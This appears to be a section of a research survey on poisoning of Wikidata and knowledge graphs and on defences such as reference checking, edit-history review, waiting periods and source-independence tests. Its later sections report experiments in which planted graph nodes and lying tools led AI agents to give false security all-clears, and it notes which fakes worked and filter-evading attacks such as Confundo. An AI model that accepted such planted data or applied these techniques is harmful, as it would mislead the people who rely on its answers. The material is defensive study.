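Software can check some references by comparing one field with another. About two thirds of the web addresses that Amaral and colleagues sampled returned structured data meant for programs. Their scripts confirmed 71 percent of the English references in this way but only 8 percent of the Dutch ones, most of which pointed to museums and similar institutions. If a birth year comes from a database that returns such data, a script can detect a changed value immediately. Dimov's source is an ordinary web page, so a program has to interpret its sentences.

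*ProVe* describes a system that estimates the probability that a cited page supports a statement. It turns the triple into a sentence, such as "Ivan Dimov was born in 1951". Then it splits the page into single sentences and pairs of neighbouring sentences, since a page may name Dimov in one sentence and give his birth year in the next. A language model scores how closely each passage relates to the triple, and the system keeps the five highest-scoring passages. Another model estimates how likely each of these is to support the triple, contradict it or do neither. A classifier then combines these estimates into the final probability.

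The researchers tested ProVe on about 400 Wikidata statements and their references, alongside two older fact-checking programs that they adapted to the task.

| System | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ProVe | 79.4% | 0.753 |
| HybridFC, text component | 86.3% | 0.618 |
| FactCheck, with alternative names | 36.9% | 0.615 |

HybridFC appears more accurate than ProVe only because 158 of the 183 references in the test data (86.3 percent) supported their statements, and HybridFC's other scores show that it labelled every reference as supporting. AUC is the better measure here because always giving the more common answer doesn't raise it. ProVe did best when the page stated the fact in plain prose, with an accuracy of 87.5 percent and an AUC of 0.908.

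ProVe processes only text, so it misses support in images and charts. It also ignores qualifiers. If someone had been Librarian of Congress twice, ProVe would produce the same sentence for both terms and couldn't determine which term the source described.

ProVe's most serious weakness for detecting poisoning is that it has trouble recognising a source that contradicts the statement. Its training examples of contradictions came from a dataset in which people had altered true sentences, and some were nothing like a Wikidata statement, such as the claim that the band Boyz II Men owns the video game *Kingdom Hearts III*. Natural contradictions usually involve a different value for the same property. For example, Wikidata gave Robert Brunton's date of birth as 23 March 1796, but the cited source gave 10 February 1796. Nothing indicates whether this was a mistake or vandalism. The researchers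 judged that only two references in their data contradicted the statement, which is too few to measure how often ProVe would catch an edit like the one to Dimov's item. ProVe might still give the reference a low score for support, which would be enough for an editor to check it.

Newer checkers based on language models can search for their own evidence instead of starting from the reference an editor chose. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) splits articles written by language models into single claims and searches for evidence using only the subject's name, so that an article can't influence the evidence used to check it. The checker labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "insufficient", and its public audit covers 20,092 claims about 2,010 subjects. On Wikidata, this approach would bypass a planted reference. For a village mayor, though, the search might find nothing, and both the true year and the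 false one would be labeled "insufficient".

*When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly deleted true triples from a graph, had software restore missing ones, and then searched for text that supported the restored facts. Between 76 and 96 percent of the correctly restored triples had no supporting text, usually because no passage mentioned both the subject and the value. Even an exhaustive search didn't find support for all of them. A filter that removed every statement without supporting text would therefore remove many true ones.

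A language model could instead judge a statement from what it learned in training. *SWORD* (2026) distorted Wikidata facts, turned them into sentences in several languages and asked models whether each sentence was true. The models' ability to reject false statements varied across languages. Dimov's birth year would be even harder to check, because a model has probably never seen it in any language.

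### Rules about values

Each Wikidata property can have constraints, which are rules about how editors should use it. There are about 30 types. Some limit what kinds of things can have the property, while others set a range for its values or allow only one value per item. When a statement breaks a rule, Wikidata shows a warning and lists the violation in a report, but the edit usually remains in place.

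The table shows how typical rules would apply to different edits to Dimov's item.

| Edit | Rule broken |
|---|---|
| Birth year changed to 2061 | A date of birth can't be in the future |
| Birth year changed to 1861 | Nobody lives for 158 years |
| 1951 added next to 1961 | A person has one date of birth |
| Item changed from a person to a village | Villages don't have a date of birth |
| 1961 replaced with 1951 | None |

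A constraint describes what is possible for people in general, and 1951 is a possible birth year. A rule could catch the last edit only if it included Dimov's actual birth year, which would make it a second copy of the fact.

A statement can break a rule and still be true. For example, if two good biographies give different birth years for someone, an editor who enters both with their sources breaks the rule that a person has one date of birth.

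Wikimedia Phabricator's *Consistency of Wikidata's Data* describes a new monthly estimate of how many mandatory constraints, the strictest kind, Wikidata's statements violate. The log gives no results. In mid-2026 the analyst could check at most 25,000 items at a time and worried that this was too few for a database with hundreds of millions of statements. A random sample of that size should be large enough to estimate an overall percentage, because the margin of error is at most about 0.6 percentage points however large the database is, but it would be too small for rarely used properties. Wikimedia Deutschland plans to combine this estimate with the one for references into a single quality score, according to Wikimedia Phabricator. The edit to Dimov's birth year would not change either part of the score.

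### What the edit history records

Wikidata stores a new revision every time somebody saves an item. Each revision has a number, a time, an author and usually a comment, and may have tags that show which tool or device the editor used (Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello, 2022, *Leveraging Wikidata's edit history in knowledge graph refinement tasks*). Comparing two neighbouring revisions shows exactly what changed, which for Dimov would be the change from 1961 to 1951.

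Undoing an edit adds a new revision that reverses the change but leaves the old revision in the history, so the false year would still be there after a correction. Administrators can remove revisions from the history only in particular circumstances, such as when the text contains private information, violates copyright or seriously attacks someone.

A patroller can therefore find out which account changed Dimov's birth year and check its other edits. But an account doesn't necessarily identify the person using it, and a new account may have no other edits. The history also doesn't show which year is right. If the item's creator had entered 1951 by mistake and a careful editor had changed it to 1961, the history would look the same except that the two years would be swapped.

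In this case, the history and the reference are most useful together, because the history shows that someone changed the value without changing its source, and the source shows which value is right. A program could list all recent edits of this kind without any information about Dimov, although many of them would be honest corrections of typing errors.

Each item also has a discussion page that records disputes. Koutsiana and colleagues found that two to four people typically take part in a debate there. Sometimes they reach no agreement and the item stays as it was, but an unanswered question about Dimov's age would still be a warning to the next editor.

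Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello also used the edit history to improve the graph. They collected 443 million revisions of 9.7 million entities, choosing important types, such as people, countries and cities, because these get more attention from editors. They then tested two ways of using the edits to predict an entity's type. One used them to choose the false examples needed to train an embedding model, and the other used them as labelled data for a classifier. Only one method did better than existing approaches.

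*RQSS* describes another project, which compared 311 weekly snapshots to find statements that editors had removed. The researchers used patterns in these removals to look for poor statements still in Wikidata, and treated deprecated statements and constraint violations as further warning signs. Weekly snapshots miss a false value that is added and removed between two of them, but the full edit history would include it.

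Removals can also be misleading evidence of poor quality. If an attacker deletes a true statement from an item that gets little attention and nobody restores it, the deletion looks just like an accepted correction. A model trained on such removals could learn to rate similar true statements as low quality.

### Ranks and disputed values

Suppose a patroller finds that an old newspaper article gave Dimov's birth year as 1951. Deleting the false value would leave it only in the edit history, and someone who read the same article might add it again. The patroller could instead keep 1951 on the item, mark it as deprecated and add the reason. Most programs would then receive only 1961, while editors could see that someone had already considered and rejected 1951.

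Wikidata editors can record doubt in several ways, such as entering "unknown value" or adding qualifiers that mark a date as approximate or a claim as a hypothesis. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* examined how often editors use these options for artworks, texts and films, with stars and galaxies as a comparison. Only a small proportion of items recorded any uncertainty or competing claims. A single value with no qualifiers may therefore mean that sources agree, or that no editor recorded a disagreement.

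Most deprecations have no stated reason, so a reader may not be able to tell why a value was rejected. Ranks can also mislead, because marking a false value as preferred hides the true one from most queries. Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello found that editors seldom change ranks, so patrollers would have fewer of these edits to review than changes to values.

### Copies without the evidence

A program that requests only Dimov's year of birth usually receives "1951" without the link to the municipality's website or the record of the edit. Copying the edit history as well would take a lot of storage. Gonzalez-Hevia and Gayo-Avello's files covered about a tenth of Wikidata's entities and stored only the differences between revisions, but they took up 401 gigabytes.

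Some systems treat a statement alone as evidence. *GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) extracted 76 facts from a language model's output about Shakespeare, Jane Austen, Karl Marx and the Second World War, and checked them by querying Wikidata for the same relations. This is reasonable for well-known subjects, but for Dimov it would confirm the false year and reject the true one. If the model had learned 1951 from an earlier copy of Wikidata, it would be repeating Wikidata's own error, so the match would not be independent evidence.

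Software that builds a graph from documents can be designed to keep the evidence. *GraphRAGProv* (2026), for example, stores the exact words that support the subject, relation and value of each triple. A language model supplies the quotations, and an ordinary program checks that they appear in the source text. If one doesn't, the program prompts the model for a correction and rejects any quotation that still doesn't match. When two passages yield the same triple, the system keeps the evidence from both, so a reader can trace an answer back to each. This prevents the model from inventing evidence, but the system would cite a false sentence in a source document just as exactly.

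## What systems that read the graph can do to protect themselves

AI agents tend to treat what a knowledge graph returns as true. Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Oracle Poisoning*, using a private graph of about 42 million nodes that maps how the parts of an organisation's software connect. Programmers' agents query it to answer questions such as whether a program can withstand SQL injection, an attack in which someone enters database commands into a web form.

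The researchers added three false nodes to the graph, including a function that supposedly cleans users' input before it reaches the database. Before this, an agent correctly answered that it could not confirm any such protection. Afterwards, it found the invented function and concluded that the risk appeared to be under control. For larger trials, they used a tool that always returned the same false data, and a repeat with a live test database gave the same results.

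The researchers tested nine models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They asked each model a yes-or-no question about SQL injection in 30 trials. One trial timed out, and the models accepted the false claim in the other 269. Six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers included caveats, but the researchers counted them as acceptance because they still gave the all-clear.

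How often the models accepted the claim depended heavily on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim in 3 percent of trials, GPT-5-mini in 7 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 55 percent. The models mostly hedged, which does not show that they recognized the claim as fake.

The quality of the fake mattered too. The table shows how often three of the models accepted it in answer to the direct question.

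| Planted function | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious name, such as "hack_sanitize_v2" | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary name, but a warning sign such as the wrong file type | 32% | 30% | 15% |
| Convincing name and mention of a security standard | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with invented reviews and security tests | 100% | 100% | 100% |

By this standard, entering a pop song as Bulgaria's national anthem is a clumsy fake, but changing the birth year of Ivan Dimov, the fictional village mayor, from 1961 to 1951 is a competent one because 1951 also looks plausible.

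There is little evidence on newer models. In a side experiment, researchers pasted the false data into the question. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted the claim in five of five trials and Gemini 3 Flash in one of five, which are too few trials to conclude much. GPT-5.4 returned only errors. Pasting the data into the question can also make a model look safer than it is. GPT-5.1 rejected the false claim every time it appeared in the question but accepted it every time it came from a tool.

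In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) tested the slightly newer GPT-5.4-mini on small data tables, with a tool that sometimes returned a false result, such as the right revenue figure attached to the wrong shop. In three agent frameworks, the model answered at least 97 percent of 34 numerical questions correctly when the tool worked, but only 32 to 62 percent when the tool returned false results, depending on the framework.

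### Defences tried on the private graph

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues also tried several defences, most of them on Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Read-only access for agents | Nobody can alter the graph through an agent's connection |
| A second tool that searches the source code | Models accepted the claim in 0 of 10, 2 of 8 and 0 of 10 trials |
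| Instructions to verify all data from tools | No effect |
| Showing the graph's earlier state | Exposed new nodes, but models still accepted altered properties in 97 to 100% of trials |
| Asking whether an attacker had planted a particular node | Models changed their minds in 97 to 100% of trials |
| Asking the model to reconsider its evidence in general | Models doubted false data in 73 to 100% of trials, and genuine data equally often |

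The warnings failed even though the models acknowledged them in their reasoning. Asking about a particular node worked, but the person asking would already have to suspect that node.

The trial that included the graph's history most resembles Wikidata. A new function is suspicious if the agent can see that it didn't exist last month. In the other version, the attacker changed an existing function's record to show that the security team had reviewed it, and the models treated this as an ordinary update. Dimov's edit history would look just as ordinary, since people often correct birth years.

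The second tool worked partly because it could show conclusively that the function didn't exist, since any real function would be in the source code. Readers can't infer anything about Dimov's birth date from his absence from another database. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave an agent access to work records that didn't mention the invented function. The agent kept its conclusion, reasoning that "not all code changes are tracked in work items."

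Querying the same source again helps only if the error is gone. Tao and Yin gave a model a second attempt at 24 questions, running each question twice. When the second lookup returned correct data, the model got all 48 answers right starting afresh and 47 reviewing its earlier work. When the second lookup returned the same false data, it got none right either way. An agent that queries Wikidata twice in a minute will almost always receive the same value both times.

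Read-only access is the strongest defence in the table, and Wikidata's interface for AI agents already has it. But anyone can still edit Wikidata through the website, and Wikidata would lose most of its contributors if it stopped allowing that. Even on the private graph, read-only access doesn't stop false data from arriving through other routes, such as the program that loads the graph. A company that uses Wikidata therefore has to control what enters its own copy.

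### Keeping a reviewed copy

*Saga* (Ilyas, Rekatsinas and colleagues, 2022) describes Apple's private graph, which combines Wikidata and Wikipedia with specialised sources on music, films, sports and other subjects. The graph's question-answering service handles billions of queries a day. Each fact carries a list of its sources and a trust score for each source. Software compares the sources, noting where they agree and disagree, to estimate the probability that the fact is correct.

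The system also holds back facts that look like errors or vandalism until a person has checked them. Staff can block or change a fact, and the correction goes straight into the live service as well as into the main graph, so the next import doesn't bring the error back. In describing this step, Ilyas and colleagues don't explain how the software recognises vandalism or how much it misses. It would probably not flag a value as ordinary as 1951.

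Saga imports only what has changed since the last copy, which also makes review easier. Suppose a small company uses 100,000 Wikidata items. If Wikidata's 860,000 daily edits were spread evenly over its 123 million entities, about 700 a day would affect those items. At two minutes each, checking them would take 23 hours, or about a day's work for three people. A company that uses popular items would have more edits to check, but many would concern languages or properties that it doesn't use.

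Data from Wikimedia Enterprise can help a company decide which edits to review. With each Wikipedia article, it supplies a model's estimate of the probability that someone will revert the latest edit, along with the editor's edit count and date of first edit, and whether the page is protected. One of its sample records shows how hard it is to choose a cutoff. An editor with 1,632 earlier edits had simplified a cell in a table about the 2024 Summer Olympics, and the model put the chance of a revert at 72 percent. A company that held back every edit above 50 percent would have held back this one.

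Some edits have no score. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Integrate revertrisk to wikidata*, engineers planned to send Wikidata edits on unscored if the scoring model failed to return a score. The customer's software therefore needs a rule for unscored edits. If it treats them as low-risk, some bad edits will get through whenever the model is overloaded.

Simpler filters that remove ill-fitting or unreferenced facts discard many true ones, and they would probably miss the change to Dimov's birth year.

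### Waiting before using an edit

A company can also delay using new edits so that Wikidata's patrollers have time to remove some of the bad ones. Wikimedia Enterprise's *New API Features April 2023* (2023) similarly suggests that a customer who distrusts one version of an article can wait for a later one that meets its standards.

Using a week-old snapshot doesn't work, because it preserves any false value it captured. A company that uses the graph should accept a new value only if it has stayed there for a whole waiting period and is still there.

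Suppose people make 100 false edits to the items that a company uses. The numbers below are invented, but they fall quickly at first and then slowly, like the survival times of Wikipedia hoaxes.

| Waiting period | False edits still in place | False edits kept out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 60 |
| 1 day | 20 | 80 |
| 1 week | 12 | 88 |
| 1 month | 9 | 91 |
| 1 year | 5 | 95 |

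Waiting an hour before using new edits keeps out 60 false ones. Extending the wait from a week to a month keeps out only three more, and it delays true changes by more than three additional weeks. With a month's wait, a company's product would still name the former mayor for a month after an election.

How long to wait depends on how much worse a false value is than an outdated one. Suppose that for every 100 false edits there are 400 genuine changes, such as a new mayor. One more hour of waiting leaves 400 outdated values on display for an extra hour. It also keeps the false edits that are still in place off display for an extra hour. Let S(d) be the number still in place after a wait of length d, U the number of genuine changes, and h the harm of a false value compared with that of an outdated one. Waiting longer pays as long as

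h × S(d) > U.

If a false value is ten times as harmful as an outdated one, the company should wait until 40 false values remain, which takes an hour. If it is 20 times as harmful, the company should wait a day. If the two are equally harmful, it shouldn't wait, because even at the start there are only 100 false values, compared with 400 outdated ones.

The best waiting period therefore differs between properties. A city's mayor changes every few years, but a dead person's birth year changes only when somebody corrects a mistake, so a long wait does little harm. Saga already combines live feeds of sports scores, share prices and flight times with slower-moving facts from the main graph, so a company could delay the slow facts without delaying the live ones.

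Corrections shouldn't have to wait. If they did, a false value that outlasted the waiting period would stay in the product for another full period after Wikidata's editors had fixed it. The company can safely accept an edit at once if it restores a value that the product used before. An attacker could exploit this to bring back an outdated value, such as the name of a former mayor, but not to introduce a new falsehood.

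A company without a live feed can get a similar effect by accepting only values that appear in two consecutive snapshots. With weekly snapshots, a false edit would have to stay in place for at least a week or be restored before the second snapshot. Making an edit just before one snapshot would no longer be enough, so this check complements the fixes Carlini and colleagues proposed for Wikipedia. Genuine changes would arrive one to two weeks late. Wikimedia Enterprise offers paying customers snapshots up to once a day, which would cut the delay to one or two days but keep out fewer false edits.

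Waiting helps only if somebody checks the item in the meantime. Wikimedia Enterprise advises treating a single revision as weak evidence, even from a highly trusted editor, and trusting an edit more only as later revisions leave it in place. Dimov's item might go a year without another edit, and the next one might come from a bot that adds a library identifier without checking his birth year. The 1951 date would then seem more reliable than it is because it had gone unchanged for so long.

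### Looking for the same answer elsewhere

A system can also check whether other sources give the same answer. *Defending Against Disinformation Attacks in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Weller, Khan and colleagues, 2022) describes an early attempt to do this with Wikipedia's text. If somebody falsifies Barack Obama's birthplace on his own page, the page about his mother, Ann Dunham, may still have the right one.

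Their program had GPT-3 write about ten differently worded questions with the same answer as the original, and retrieved 100 passages for each. It trusted an answer if more than five different passages contained it. If the answer to the original question failed this test, the program took a majority vote among the new questions' answers that passed.

The researchers simulated attacks by replacing the right answer throughout Wikipedia pages. They scored only questions that the systems had answered correctly beforehand, so accuracy started at 100 percent. On one set of questions, poisoning a single page per question cut one system's accuracy to about 50 percent. The defence improved accuracy by up to 14 percentage points on that set and by up to 19 on another, where it raised accuracy from 14 to 33 percent under the heaviest poisoning. The researchers checked 20 of the correct answers given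 under heavy poisoning by hand and found that 13 came from the model's memory rather than from clean passages.

Most of the questions were about well-known people and places. Weller and colleagues expected the method to work less well for obscure subjects, which appear on fewer pages. It would also be harder to apply to Wikidata, which usually stores a fact once. Editors do record some facts twice, such as a marriage on both spouses' items, but the graph may hold no other evidence of when Dimov was born.

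*Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026) describes two later defences that handle conflicting passages differently. TrustRAG groups similar passages to find suspicious ones, then has a language model compare the rest with its own knowledge. RobustRAG gets a separate answer from each passage and combines the answers, so one bad passage can influence only one of those answers. This works only while good passages outnumber bad ones. An attacker who adds 20 false triples about a subject with three true ones has a majority.

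Filters meant to remove poisoned text before it reaches the model are also fragile, according to *Cordon-MAS* (2026), because attackers can design text to get past them. Confundo, a recent attack, trains a model to write false passages that still work after the defender's software rewords and reorders them. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) proposes changing the language model itself to restrict which parts of the retrieved text it can relate to one another.

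### Whether the sources are independent

Counting how many sources agree assumes that the sources are independent. Suppose an agent finds 1951 as Dimov's birth year on Wikidata, in a Wikipedia infobox and on a genealogy website. If the infobox and the website both copy Wikidata, all three values come from one edit.

Language models often miss this. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested four models on news reports about invented people, so that the models had no other information about them. The table shows how often the models accepted a false claim.

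| Model | One report | Three identical reprints | Three reports in different words | Three reprints, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated reprints as confirmation even when a note told them not to. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the note but went too far, rejecting every claim that came with it, including true ones, although it had accepted 64 percent of the false claims based on a single report. It seems to have treated the note as a warning rather than as information about the number of sources.

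Some models can recognise that sources share an origin and still give that origin too much weight. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) found this with medical publications that report on the same clinical trial.

A company could instead set a fixed rule, such as accepting a statement only if it has at least two independent sources. Metales and colleagues simulated rules of this kind. Requiring three reports let in every copied lie and only a quarter of the truths. Software that grouped near-identical reports and required two separate groups let in half of the truths, because the other half had only one source. It also let in 57 percent of the copied lies. Each lie had ten copies, and the software failed to recognise each copy 8 percent of the time, so the chance of missing at least one was

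1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 57 percent.

Every missed copy looked like a new source, so an attacker gains by making more copies.

The rule worked better when it was used only to select the reports given to a language model. In a test with 15,084 real news articles into which the researchers had inserted claims, phi4 accepted 57 to 67 percent of the lies when it was given every report. When it was given one report from each group, it accepted 9 percent of the lies if the others were plain copies, 14 percent if a language model had reworded them, and 34 percent if the rewording had also added invented details. The share of true claims accepted also fell, by 2.4 points for phi4 and 10 points for Llama 3.2.

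To find reworded copies, the software checked how many of a report's names, numbers and quotations were missing from an earlier report. This caught 91 percent of phi4's plain rewrites, but only 17 percent of articles that journalists had written themselves from the same source. Metales and colleagues describe sources that agree on a lie without copying each other as an unsolved problem.

These text comparisons wouldn't help much with triples, because "born in 1951" looks the same whether a website copied it from Wikidata or found it in a parish register.

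Sources can also be partly independent. Two databases may take their dates from the same register but make their own copying mistakes. For numerical estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give the standard result that k sources are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five databases with a correlation of 0.8 are worth 5 / 4.2, or about 1.2 sources. If they are exact copies, ρ is 1 and they are worth one.

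Shao and colleagues tested whether it helps to tell a model to count each source once. In their puzzles, two sources each supplied three reports on a yes-or-no question, and each report had a 65 percent chance of being right. Three agreeing reports are still 65 percent likely to be right if they are copies, but about 86 percent likely if their errors are independent. The prompt included how dependent the reports were, so the researchers could calculate the exact answer.

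Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction almost perfectly. When the errors were independent, following it raised their mean squared error by 0.044, which corresponds to a typical error of about 21 percentage points. Applying the rule exactly gives almost the same error, so the models must have been nearly right without the instruction. When reports were exact copies, the rule gave the correct answer.

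These newer models could do the arithmetic when told how the sources were related, but an agent that reads Wikidata and a genealogy website usually lacks this information. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that using several agents doesn't solve this, because three agents that search the same database may provide much less independent information than their number suggests. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) cites related work in which differently worded passages created false agreement and got past filters for duplicates.

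The timing of changes can reveal some copying. If the genealogy website listed 1961 until shortly after the Wikidata edit and then switched to 1951, it probably takes its data from Wikidata. The municipality's page still lists 1961, so it did not copy the edit. A program could check this using archived copies of the pages, but a website that first appeared after the edit has no earlier version to compare.
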